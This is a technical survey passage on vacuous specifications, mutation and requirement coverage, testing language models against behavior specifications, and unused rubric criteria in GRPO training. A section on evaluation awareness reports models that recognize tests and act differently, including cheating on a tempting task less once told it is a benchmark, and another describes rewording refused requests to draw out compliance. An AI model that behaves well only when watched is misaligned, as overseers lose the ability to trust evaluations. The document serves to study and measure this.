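These mistakes are easy to make. In *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016) analyzed 87 specifications from an earlier study. In that study, 20 people with little or no experience and 10 from industry used a graphical tool to formalize requirements for a car. Five specifications were either always true or impossible to satisfy, nine had redundant clauses, and five more had a clause with no effect.

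Training in logic doesn't prevent such errors. In a separate survey, a respondent with a background in formal logic had to express that at some time in the first 30 seconds, the car exceeds a speed of 100 and stays above it for 20 seconds. The respondent wrote "if" instead of "and", so the answer required only that at some moment in the first 30 seconds, *if* the speed is above 100, it stays there for 20 seconds. Every possible car passes, because any moment at 100 or below satisfies this condition, and a car with no such moment is above 100 for the full 30 seconds, which also satisfies it.

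Dokhanchi and colleagues also adapt the vacuity check to rules with time limits. One rule requires the engine speed to be above 3,000 for the first 30 seconds if the car exceeds 100 within 40 seconds. A test of this rule is vacuous if the car stays at or below 100 for those 40 seconds, even if it goes faster later. For nested rules, their algorithm adds up the time limits to find the window in which each "if" clause can affect the verdict.

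### Changing the system instead

The converse check changes the system and leaves the specification alone. If the verdict stays the same, the specification does not constrain whatever changed. *Coverage Metrics for Formal Verification* (Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi, 2003) describes a basic version that flips one output signal in one state of a circuit and checks the formula again.

This doesn't work for changes that delete something, because a rule that holds in every run still holds when there are fewer runs. For these, they propose checking whether the reduced system passes vacuously. Take the rule that every grant to user 1 is eventually followed by a grant to user 2. If the only state with a grant to user 1 is deleted, the rule still holds, but only because user 1 never gets a grant. The deleted state therefore mattered to the rule, even though deleting it caused no failure.

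In software, this is mutation testing, and the *mutation score* is the share of the changed programs, or mutants, that the tests detect. Testers call a method *pseudo-tested* if deleting its whole body makes no test fail. In the study of Java projects, 9% of the methods were pseudo-tested.

*Modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC, checks for similar gaps without changing anything. Aviation standards require it for the most safety-critical flight software. For each condition in a decision, the tests must include two cases showing that the condition can change the outcome while the others stay fixed. To cover "wet" in the rule about wet cells, the tests would need a robot that enters a dry cell and passes, and one that enters a wet cell and fails, which a correct robot never does.

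Testers who apply the idea to requirements can instead look for tests that pass because of only one condition. A robot that crosses a dry cell passes only because the cell is dry, and a robot that goes around a puddle passes only because it stays out of the water. World A includes the first case but not the second, which agrees with the vacuity check.

A rule that the tester evaluates only once needs separate tests for these cases, because whenever "dry or stays out" is true, at least one of the two conditions is unnecessary at that moment. A rule that has to hold throughout a run can need both conditions in the same run, as when a robot first crosses a dry cell and later avoids a wet one. The more general theorem that Dokhanchi and colleagues state, that every passing run of a formula with an "or" leaves some condition unnecessary, is therefore too broad.

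### False alarms and missed problems

Later work doesn't support the claim that a vacuous pass always points to a real problem. Purandare and Somenzi describe a false alarm in the dining philosophers, a standard exercise in which neighbors at a round table share chopsticks. The rule that two neighbors can't hold the same chopstick referred to each philosopher's overall state, such as "holding the right one" or "holding both." The check reported vacuous passes because a shorter rule about individual chopsticks would have been enough, but the two rules were equivalent, so nothing was wrong. Purandare and Somenzi consider the ratio of useful reports to noise quite good, but they don't count how many of their 547 vacuous passes led to a correction.

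Ben-David, Copty and colleagues (2015), in *Vacuity in practice*, also note that engineers don't regard every vacuous pass as a problem. They recommend a narrower check for *temporal antecedent failure*, which extends the case of the request that never comes to more complex temporal formulas. In their experience, this type of vacuity always indicates a problem and takes negligible extra time to find. This check seems the best place to start for a developer with many rules and little time.

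The standard check can also be too lenient. In *Parameterized Vacuity*, Samer and Veith (2004) argue that the common definition captures only extreme cases. Suppose a designer writes that a grant must come "eventually," and in every run it comes at the next step. The word "grant" affects the verdict, so the pass isn't vacuous, but the circuit could become much slower without violating the rule.

A deeper objection is that the result can depend on how someone wrote the formula or the model. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, consider a rule that makes a signal p predictable: in every state, either p is true in all possible next states or it is false in all of them. The rule mentions p twice, once with a negation and once without, so neither *true* nor *false* makes the rule hardest to satisfy at both occurrences. Replacing both occurrences with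 *true*, or both with *false*, gives a statement that always holds. A simple check would therefore conclude that p is irrelevant, even though p is the only signal in the rule.

Allowing other formulas as replacements helps, but then the result depends on what else is in the model. In a model with a single state that repeats forever, no replacement makes the rule false. If the developer adds an unrelated signal q that changes unpredictably, replacing p with q makes the rule false, so p now counts as relevant even though nothing about p has changed. Gurfinkel and Chechik solve this by calling p irrelevant only if it is irrelevant in every model with equivalent behavior. In general this check takes exponential time or worse, but for several useful classes of formulas it is no harder than model checking.

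The definitions agree for a part that occurs only once, so developers can avoid most of this trouble by checking one occurrence at a time. However, this approach has the same problem that duplicate lawn penalties caused. In a rule of the form "p or p," each copy looks unnecessary when checked alone, but removing both makes the rule impossible to satisfy.

Mutation scores have a different weakness. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, and no correct specification can reject them. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Java method that switches letters between upper and lower case. A language model wrote a specification for it that a verifier accepted, but the specification only required a lowercase letter to become *some* uppercase letter, so it allowed "a" to become "Q". It scored 0.36 on 33 mutants. An exact specification scored only 0.94,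 because two mutants were equivalent to the original. An empty specification scored 0.09, because the verifier couldn't prove a safety check in the mutated code and every failed proof counted as a detection.

Some tools change a program's outputs instead of its code. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) warns that when several outputs are valid, the changed output may also be valid. A specification that allows either of two equally short routes would then look too weak because it accepts both.

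It is also unclear how well these measures predict whether a test suite will catch real faults. The evidence on code coverage is mixed, and there is less evidence on specification coverage. Ball and Kupferman support their argument with small constructed examples, which show that an unused clause can lead to a bug but not how often it does.

### Current tools and specifications written by language models

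Some verification tools now offer vacuity checks as a routine option. One is Certora's tool for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. According to Certora's documentation page *Vacuity*, the tool marks vacuous rules as verified by default, so users have to turn on the extra checks. The basic check, described in Certora's *Checking Specifications*, adds the statement "assert false" to the end of each rule. If the rule still passes, no execution reaches that point.

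Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks* gives an example of a rule that deposits some tokens, transfers them to a recipient, and then checks that the recipient's balance is positive. Both calls use the same settings, including the amount of currency sent with the call. The deposit fails if that amount is zero and the transfer fails if it isn't, so no execution reaches the final check. The rule therefore passes no matter what the contract does with the balance.

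An advanced mode examines the parts of each assertion. For "if p then q," it reports when p is always false, p is always true, or q is always true. Certora recommends starting with the basic mode because the advanced mode flags some correct rules. It also cautions that the vacuity check is not a good measure of coverage and refers users to mutation testing instead.

Many projects now use language models to write specifications, often with too little checking. *LASA* (Ankireddy, Paria and colleagues, 2025) reports that current methods often produce vacuous assertions about hardware security. None of the 11 earlier approaches in its comparison checked for vacuity.

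Misu and colleagues measured this problem for Java. Of 14,936 specifications that a verifier had accepted, 22.7% had no postcondition, meaning that they placed no requirement on the method's result. The rate was 2.6% with one family of prompts and about a third with two others. Two older tools that don't use language models had rates of 17% and 21%, so the problem isn't specific to language models.

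Having a postcondition wasn't enough either. Only 35.6% of the accepted specifications both held in most valid runs and rejected most wrong outputs. Misu and colleagues then gave coding agents separate scores for preconditions and postconditions, which distinguished clauses that were too strict from those that were too loose. The agents could not have identified which clause to change from a single mutation score. With the separate scores, they wrote adequate specifications for more tasks, measured on tests they hadn't seen.

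In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found even lower success rates. They asked six models to write specifications for 164 small programming tasks in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Each specification had to accept all the correct examples, an average of 756 per task, and reject ten wrong outputs from mutated programs. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on 28% of the tasks, and the weakest on 1.2%.

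These numbers probably understate the quality of the specifications. Yang and colleagues counted a correct example as accepted only if a model could prove it. Even for specifications that human experts had written and reviewed, the best model could prove all the correct examples for only 30% of the tasks. Rejecting a wrong output was easier, because a model only had to judge that the specification excluded it. The models were also from 2025 or earlier, so the results may be a poor guide to current ones.

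The share of wrong outputs that a specification rejects can also serve as a training signal. *SpecRL* (2026) uses a language model to propose plausible wrong outputs, such as off-by-one results, and takes the share rejected as the specification's completeness score. Its programs always return the same output for the same input, so any other output counts as wrong. This works when only one answer is correct. But if the developer would accept either of two equally short routes, a specification that accepts only the program's choice could score higher than one that accepts both.

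## Matching tests to the clauses of a language model's behavior specification

Some companies that build language models publish long documents about how the models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Both are written in ordinary English, so no program can replace a clause with its hardest value and recompute the verdict. Someone has to read the clauses and the tests and decide which test bears on which clause.

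The procedure starts with splitting the document into clauses that each require one thing. The tester then sets aside the clauses that no prompt could test. For each of the others, the tester looks for prompts whose answers would be evidence about that clause in particular, and decides what kind of answer would violate it. Any clause that ends up without a prompt goes on a list. Here is how this works for four parts of the Model Spec:

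| Clause | Testable by prompting? | Example of a test | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' instructions outrank users' | yes | The developer allows only one haiku per answer, and the user asks for three | anything except a single haiku |
| Assume that users have good intentions | yes | A user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company | asking the user to justify the business ethically |
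| OpenAI won't use system messages to make ChatGPT less objective | no | none | none |
| Rules for conversations with images | yes | none in the public test set of March 2026 | undecided |

The third clause is a promise about the company's conduct. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Model Spec includes several such commitments, which go beyond measurable model behavior. Testing the model cannot confirm that the company keeps them, however many prompts are used.

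### OpenAI's Model Spec Evals

The haiku test comes from a set that Guo and Wolfe (2026) released in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* for the text-only parts of the Model Spec. They identified 225 "focus areas," each a substantive clause in the document, and wrote 596 short conversations to test them, with help from models such as GPT-5. At least one researcher checked whether each prompt was realistic and tested its clause.

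Each prompt has a short rubric that describes compliance in that situation. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, receives the whole Model Spec, the conversation and the rubric, and scores the answer from 1 to 7. The final score is the median of five gradings, and a 6 or 7 counts as compliant.

The researchers also tested the rubrics by writing hypothetical answers to each prompt, having people label them compliant or noncompliant, and checking whether grading with the rubric produced the same labels. This check shows whether a test can fail when it should, which nobody had established for the detectors in Jeon's release gate.

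GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts, o3 on 80%, GPT-5 Instant on 82% and GPT-5 Thinking on 89%. The later GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 84% and 87%. Some of the improvement over the oldest models is an artifact, because OpenAI changed the Model Spec after training them. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute numbers too seriously, since the score doesn't weight clauses by importance or by how often they come up, and counts a lapse in tone as much as a breach of a hard safety rule.

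They also note that the set has no prompts for the sections on images or on agentic settings, where the model takes actions with tools, although OpenAI measures these internally in other ways. The prompts describe simple, everyday situations and don't try to trick the model. The mapping from clauses to prompts also goes out of date when the spec changes. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how OpenAI reorganized the document around five values in October 2026 and added and retired sections, so someone now has to check the March prompts against the new text.

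### What two or three prompts per clause can establish

Each focus area has 2.6 prompts on average. That is enough to exercise a clause, but validating it requires tests that a model following a wrong version of the clause would fail. A model passes the haiku test if it ranks developers above users, but also if it obeys whichever instruction comes first or whichever asks for less text. A tester could rule out the last possibility with a conversation in which the developer requires every answer in three languages and the user wants only one.

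A little arithmetic shows the other limitation. If a model violates a clause in a share p of the situations where it applies, it passes n randomly chosen tests with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

A model that violates a clause 20% of the time has a 51% chance (0.8³) of passing three tests. At 95% confidence, three passes rule out only violation rates above 63%, and ruling out rates above 5% takes 59 passes. These figures are optimistic because they assume the prompts are a random sample of real use, which a set of simple everyday prompts is not.

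The rubrics raise a separate problem because the grader sees both the Model Spec and a rubric that restates what the clause requires in each case. If the rubric alone determines the grade, OpenAI could rewrite the clause without changing any result, much as the designer of the delivery robot could remove one of two duplicate lawn penalties. The tests would still measure the model's behavior, but not whether the clause's wording conveys what its writers meant. Grading the same answers with and without the rubric would help separate the rubric's effect from the clause's, and might also reveal clauses that different models interpret differently. Guo and Wolfe also see this use for the rubrics, but leave it for later work.

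The set is still a good way to find clauses that a model regularly ignores. OpenAI says the set is meant to cover as many of the document's assertions as possible with a few examples each, and the company relies on other tests for detail.

### Letting a model write the prompts

Writing more prompts per clause is easier if a language model does it. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) automated most of the procedure for three documents: 46 statements from OpenAI's Model Spec, 49 from Anthropic's constitution and 23 rules for Sparrow, a Google chatbot. It produced 20 prompts per statement, 2,360 in total, and tested 16 models from six companies.

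For each statement, GPT-4.1 invents situations where the statement would apply. For a statement about being "rationally optimistic," one situation was a student looking for encouragement after failing an exam. GPT-4.1 then turns each situation into prompts, answers them, and scores the answers from 1 to 5 to guide the next round. The researchers picked 20 prompts spread evenly across the scores so the final set would produce both good and bad answers. They checked only a small random sample by hand. In the audit, a judge model reads the statement with examples of good and bad answers and decides whether each new answer complies.

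The main measure is whether a company's model follows the company's own document, as judged by that same model. Ahmed and colleagues consider this a minimum standard. Anthropic's models met it 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, and because of how the prompts were chosen, the scores don't estimate how often violations happen in ordinary use. The scores also can't be compared fairly between companies, because each company's models had to follow a different document.

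If the prompts were a random sample, twenty passes would rule out violation rates above 14%, a much tighter bound than three passes would give. But GPT-4.1 wrote all the prompts, and it can miss situations just as the robot's designer missed wet floors. If it doesn't associate a situation with a clause, the set probably won't include that situation, however many prompts it generates.

Reading the failed answers revealed a mistake in the specification that the score alone made look like a mistake by the models. Most models scored badly on OpenAI's statement about preventing imminent harm, which tells the model to give a disclaimer and only generic safety advice. In one case, the judges failed every selected model for explaining how to perform CPR. Ahmed and colleagues blame the wording of the statement, since CPR is what would prevent the harm. This wording would do more damage if a developer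 used it to reward answers during training.

### Tracing failures back to documented claims

Developers also publish *system cards*, which report on a new model's abilities, risks and test results. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) uses the statements about safe behavior in these reports as the specification. Its method, LEST, follows the whole procedure from splitting the document to listing the gaps. The paper applies LEST to the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for three topics: self-harm and mental health, violent and harmful content, and bias.

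| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate statements that software extracted | 178 |
| Actual safety claims | 56 |
| Claims testable by prompting | 29 |
| Testable claims with at least one matching benchmark prompt | 17 |
| Testable claims that a failure to refuse would contradict | 11 |
| Of those 11, claims with a matching prompt | 9 |
| Of those 9, claims that a confirmed failure contradicted | 6 |

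Three researchers made each of these judgments separately and went with the majority. Of the 27 claims that prompting couldn't test, 18 were about the model's internal workings or about an evaluation that outsiders can't repeat. Another 6 were about one component in isolation, such as a filter, and no prompt could objectively settle the last 3. Prompting could test 20 of the 31 claims in the document about Claude, but only 9 of the 25 in the one about GPT-5.5.

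The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a public collection of requests that a model should refuse. The researchers chose 97 that fit the three topics and matched a prompt to a claim only if the model's answer would be evidence about that claim. By this standard, 12 of the 29 testable claims had no test, even though the benchmark had prompts on all three topics.

Testers also need to decide separately for each claim what counts as a failure. If a system card states that a model will occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts, a tester who gets the model to comply has confirmed the claim. Moshood and colleagues used only one criterion, which counted a failure when the model refused a request but complied with a reworded version. This criterion suited 11 of the claims.

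Claude refused 94 of the 97 original requests and GPT-5.5 refused 93. Software then reworded the requests in ways that were supposed to keep their meaning, which produced 1,836 new prompts. Three automated judges voted on every answer and flagged 312 cases where a refusal had turned into compliance.

Human reviewers checked all 312 cases and confirmed 19. In 159, the new wording had lost the harmful intent, so there was nothing left to refuse. The intent was clearly still there in 88, and the rest were unclear or divided the reviewers. The reviewers then read the answers in the cases where the intent was clear or uncertain, and found that most did not really comply.

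The rewording was much better than this suggests. In a separate sample of 150 reworded prompts, 89% kept the harmful intent, compared with 28% of the flagged ones. The difference comes from selection, since a model is more likely to answer a request that has accidentally become harmless. A tester who checks prompt quality on a random sample will therefore underestimate how many apparent failures are false alarms. These false alarms resemble the equivalent mutants in software testing.

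The finding that 6 of 9 claims were contradicted rests on very few answers. Four of the six are about Claude and mental health, where the study confirmed only one failure by Claude, so a single answer must have contradicted all four. Another is about Claude and bias, also with one confirmed failure. The system card states, in discussing results on a particular benchmark of bias questions, that the model's behavior there "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs." The researchers read this as a general claim and counted an answer that listed offensive terms as a contradiction. The answer was clearly bad, but whether it contradicts the system card depends on how broadly one reads the statement.

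At least 10 of the 19 confirmed failures contradicted none of the claims in the study. Six were answers by Claude about violent or harmful content that didn't bear on any of those claims, and four were answers by GPT-5.5 about bias, a topic on which the researchers had found no claims in its system card. Checking a document clause by clause can't replace looking for bad behavior directly, because the document may not address that behavior.

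For the remaining 3 of the 9 claims, Moshood and colleagues report "no counterexample observed." They keep this separate from "not covered," and neither label means the claim is true. They may also have missed failures, because people reviewed only the cases that the automated judges had flagged. The three researchers agreed moderately on two of the hardest questions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.46 on whether refusal was the right criterion and 0.56 on whether an apparent failure was real.

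### Using attention to match tests to requirements

Matching by hand takes a lot of time. Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, try to automate it for a simpler kind of specification, a prompt that asks a language model to write a program. One of their examples asks for a function called rounded_avg with three requirements:

1. Compute the average of the integers from n through m.
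2. Round it to the nearest integer and convert it to binary.
3. Return −1 if n is greater than m.

Three tests check that the inputs (1, 5) give 3 in binary, (7, 13) give 10 in binary, and (7, 5) give −1. Suppose the model's program omits the third requirement. The first two tests execute every line of the faulty program and pass, so code coverage is complete. The third test finds the bug but adds nothing to code coverage, because the missing line isn't there to execute.

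The method estimates which requirements a test covers without running any program. It first splits the prompt into separate requirements. A language model then reads all of them together with one test and judges whether the test follows from them. The method records the probability of the answer "yes" and converts it into a measure of surprise, or entropy:

H = −log P(yes)

Next, the method emphasizes one requirement. Language models use numerical *attention* weights to determine how strongly each part of a text influences the processing of the rest. The method raises the weights for that requirement until it receives at least a tenth of the attention, then computes H again. The test covers the requirement if

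H(with emphasis) − H(without emphasis) < τ

where τ is a threshold at or below zero. If emphasis raises the probability of "yes" from 0.80 to 0.85, for example, H falls from 0.22 to 0.16, a change of −0.06. With τ = −0.05 the requirement counts as covered, and with τ = −0.10 it doesn't. Because changing the attention weights creates some noise of its own, Tambon and colleagues tuned the threshold on a small set of examples. The coverage score is the share of requirements that at least one test covers.

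For rounded_avg, the method linked the first two tests to requirements 1 and 2 and the last test to requirement 3. Without the last test, it would have correctly reported requirement 3 as uncovered.

To test whether such reports help, the researchers collected programs with bugs that a first set of tests had missed. The programs covered 88 tasks from one benchmark and 68 from another. The researchers then had a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, write additional tests. In one condition the model received the faulty program with the unexecuted lines marked, and in the other it received the prompt with the uncovered requirements marked.

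| Share of faulty programs | Guided by code coverage | Guided by prompt coverage |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+: a new test triggered the fault | 61.4% | 92.0% |
| HumanEval+: a new test detected the fault | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| LiveCodeBench: a new test triggered the fault | 51.5% | 76.5% |
| LiveCodeBench: a new test detected the fault | 23.5% | 57.4% |

A test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program behave differently from a correct one, but it detects the fault only if it also expects the right answer. Tests written from the code often triggered faults without detecting them, perhaps because the model took its expected answers from the faulty program. This supports writing tests from the specification, as Ball and Kupferman also recommend, but is weaker evidence for the attention measure. The experiment did not test the prompt without markings or with random ones, so some of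 the gain may come simply from reading the requirements.

Its own example shows that a test can be linked to a requirement without checking all of it. The averages of 1 through 5 and 7 through 13 are exactly 3 and 10, so neither test needs rounding, and a program that always rounded down would pass both. The method still counts requirement 2 as covered because the tests involve the conversion to binary. The average of consecutive integers is always either a whole number or exactly halfway between two, so rounding matters only for ties, and "nearest" doesn't specify which way to round a tie. A tester who tried (1, 4), with an average of 2.5, would discover this gap in the prompt.

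A drop in surprise indicates that a test and a requirement are related, but not that the test would catch a violation. The way to check that is to break the requirement on purpose and rerun the test. Tambon and colleagues acknowledge that attention may not reflect how a model reasons, and treat their score as an approximation. The score seems most useful for finding requirements that are unrelated to any test. Outsiders mostly can't access the attention weights of current commercial models, so the researchers could use only open ones.

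### Models that recognize tests

A passed test is evidence about deployment only if the model behaves the same way in both, and many models can tell them apart. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models it examined, a simple classifier could separate test prompts from deployment prompts using the model's internal activity. In the system card for its Mythos 5 model, Anthropic describes rates of test recognition as significant and "not always verbalized."

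How much this matters depends on two quantities. Suppose a model follows a clause with probability a when it believes it is in a test and b when it doesn't. If it has this belief in a share t of the tests and a share d of real conversations, then

test pass rate − deployment pass rate = (t − d)(a − b)

Suppose a model complies with a clause 98% of the time when it takes an interaction to be a test and 80% of the time otherwise. If it recognizes 50% of tests and mistakes 2% of deployment interactions for tests, its compliance is 89% in testing and about 80% in deployment. If recognizing a test makes no difference to its behavior, the gap disappears no matter how often it recognizes one.

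Developers mostly report how often models recognize tests, which is easier to measure than how recognition changes their behavior. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 found internal signs that test recognition had influenced a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behavior. Without that estimate, readers can't correct the pass rates for the effect of test recognition.

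*EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because it is in a test, or badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and co-authors in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. It also cites a case where an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation.

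*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. It tested six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, where an agent on a long task runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the safety tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated didn't significantly change its performance. Telling it the correct objective raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong one lowered the rate.

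An experiment with a newer model seems to contradict this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added a line saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result covers a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. It may also fit Hsu and Arnesen's finding, since the added line revealed roughly what the test was measuring as well as that it was a test.

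A good test of a single clause isolates it, as the haiku prompt does, but that makes the test's purpose easy to guess. If a model's behavior depends on the purpose it infers, the tests that best isolate a clause may be the least representative of how the model treats that clause in real use. Nobody seems to have measured this effect for individual clauses. A developer could do so by comparing pass rates on obvious and inconspicuous prompts that test the same clause.

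Another option is to make t closer to d. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* does this by having a new model continue conversations from actual use. The model then suspects a test about as rarely as it does in production, unlike in traditional evaluations. However, OpenAI notes that these replays cover only problems that are reasonably common in current traffic, while targeted tests can cover behavior that almost never occurs. For a clause about a rare emergency, a developer may have to choose between a prompt that the model is likely to recognize as a test and no test at all.

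### Reporting the clauses that nobody tested

An outsider usually can't tell which clauses a developer tested. Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, published by the research organization GovAI, gives the example of OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding agent. The card discusses how the model avoids destroying data, but doesn't clearly evaluate whether the model stays within the scope the user agreed to or stops to ask for approval when it should, though OpenAI specifies both behaviors.

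Chan proposes that for every behavior in a specification, the system card should either report an evaluation or explain why there wasn't one. If the specification divides a behavior into parts, such as "do not lie" and "express uncertainty" under honesty, the system card should do the same. Developers should also publish results from after deployment and significant violations. OpenAI's public test set already provides part of this for text-only behavior, since anyone can see which clauses have prompts.

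The main danger of reporting adherence rates is that it would give developers a reason to write worse specifications. As Chan points out, a company under pressure to show good results could make its clauses vaguer or omit those its models are likely to break. Readers may also struggle to interpret a figure such as 95% adherence, and can't easily verify it. A list of untested clauses is simpler to check against the published document. The list would be more informative if it also gave the number of prompts for each tested clause and the situations they covered, because otherwise a clause tested with two easy prompts would look the same as one tested with two hundred.

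## Reward criteria that have no effect during training

Developers also use written criteria to train language models, and a criterion can have no effect on training even when a second language model, the judge, checks every response against it. Reinforcement learning requires a number, the reward, for each response. In mathematics or programming, software can compare the answer with a known solution or run tests. Medical advice can't be checked so simply, so developers write a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for a particular prompt. The judge marks each response on each criterion, and the weighted marks add up to the reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats the simple check as a special case, a rubric with a single criterion.

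One question in *RuACT* (2026), a study of unused criteria, describes a 39-year-old man with seizures, brain swelling and a very high ammonia level, and asks how his disease is inherited. Its rubric has ten criteria. Before training, the model Qwen3-4B wrote eight responses. All eight met the criterion for linking the lab results to the right family of disorders, and none met the criterion for giving the right pattern of inheritance, so neither criterion could help distinguish between the responses during training.

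### Why a uniform mark cancels

The usual training method is *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes a group of G responses to the same prompt. If e_ij is 1 when response i meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, w_j is the criterion's weight and Z is the sum of the positive weights, the reward is

R_i = Σ w_j e_ij / Z, summing over j

GRPO then computes each response's *advantage*, where R̄ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation:

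A_i = (R_i − R̄) / σ

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Older methods train a separate model to estimate the expected reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that in GRPO the advantage depends only on how a response compares with other responses to the same prompt.

Now suppose every response gets the same mark c on criterion j. The criterion adds w_j c / Z to every reward, and therefore also to the average, so it disappears from the difference:

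R_i − R̄ = Σ w_k (e_ik − ē_k) / Z, summing over the other criteria k

Here ē_k is the average mark on criterion k. The weight w_j is still part of Z, but Z divides the differences and σ alike, so it cancels too. (In practice, programmers add a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the cancellation very slightly inexact.)

For example, suppose a parent asks about a child's rash and the model writes four responses:

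| | Weight | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses clear language | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Names the likely cause | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Explains home treatment | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lists warning signs | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Reward** | | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| **Advantage** | | +1.26 | +0.63 | −0.63 | −1.26 |

The criterion for warning signs has the highest weight but doesn't affect the advantages. If the developer raises that weight from 4 to 40, the rewards shrink to 0.13, 0.11, 0.07 and 0.04, but the advantages stay the same. Deleting the first and last criteria doesn't change the advantages either.

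This differs from the wet-floor weight in world A, which never applied to anything. The judge did check all four responses for warning signs, so the group exercised the criterion, but its weight had no effect. Its wording could have mattered, because a stricter or looser version might have divided the responses.

The cancellation depends on adding up the marks. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the sum with a statistical model that estimates a response's quality from its whole pattern of marks. The effect of one mark then depends on the others, so a mark that every response receives can still change how far apart their estimated qualities are.

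### How many criteria are inactive

*RuACT* calls a criterion inactive in a group of responses if every response meets it or every response fails it. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with ordinary GRPO on RaR-Medicine, a collection of medical questions with rubrics. Training took 200 steps, with 64 questions per step and eight responses per question. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, judged the responses. This gave 122,768 observations, each for one criterion on one question at one step.

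| Marks within the group | Share of observations |
|---|---|
| No response met the criterion | 25.19% |
| Some responses met it | 39.12% |
| Every response met it | 35.69% |

Three-quarters of the groups contained both kinds of inactive criterion, and only about 1% contained neither.

In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in two other models before any rubric training. Across 1,300 prompts, 17–26% of criteria were always met and 20–33% were never met. The weights people had assigned were almost unrelated to how much the marks varied, and about half of the criteria with the highest weights were inactive. A high weight therefore doesn't mean a criterion had much influence on training.

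Tyagi and colleagues shift weight toward criteria on which the responses differ. Their models reached a given score in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps than with fixed weights. But when Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried this kind of reweighting in *Rubric Dropout*, it did worse than plain GRPO according to a stronger judge. Reweighting can also only strengthen differences that already exist. As Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation*, it can't introduce a behavior that none of the sampled responses contains.

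### Teaching the missing behavior and refining the marks

Never-met and always-met criteria need different remedies. When a criterion is never met, the model has no successful example to learn from. Sampling more responses helps only a little. With 64 new attempts per question, *RuACT* found a successful response for just 21% of these criteria. But the untrained model was capable of the behavior and rarely produced it unasked. It met the criterion 91.25% of the time when the prompt included it, compared with 1.13% under the ordinary prompt and 3.38% with generic instructions.

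The first half of the remedy uses this ability by adding as many as three never-met criteria to the prompt and having the model write a guided response. If that response earns a higher total reward than all eight ordinary ones, the model is trained to match a copy of itself whose prompt includes the added criteria. Both predict each next word of the best ordinary response, and training moves the model's predictions toward the copy's. The aim is for the model to respond as if its prompt included the criteria when it doesn't. The method compares total rewards because a guided response can meet the added criteria but neglect others. Only 45% of the guided responses passed this comparison.

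Responses that all meet a criterion can still differ in how well they meet it, which a mark of met or unmet doesn't show. A separate judge that scored responses from 0 to 1 found differences in quality for 71% of always-met criteria. The second half of the remedy therefore splits an always-met criterion into narrower ones and keeps up to three that some responses meet and others don't. These share half of the original weight. Suppose "uses clear language" yields the narrower criterion "explains every medical term," and only response 4 meets it. The original criterion now adds 1 point to every response instead of 2, and response 4 gets 1 point from the narrower criterion. Response 4's reward stays at 0.2, and response 3's falls to the same value.

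Qwen3-4B averaged 59.12% on four medical and scientific benchmarks after training with the full method, compared with 56.52% after plain GRPO and 52.79% before training. The gain over GRPO was 4.6 points on one benchmark, ResearchQA, but only half a point on another. The average gain was similar with a second evaluation judge. The researchers used a single random seed, so the variation between training runs is unknown. The method also needs extra computation to generate guided responses and new criteria.

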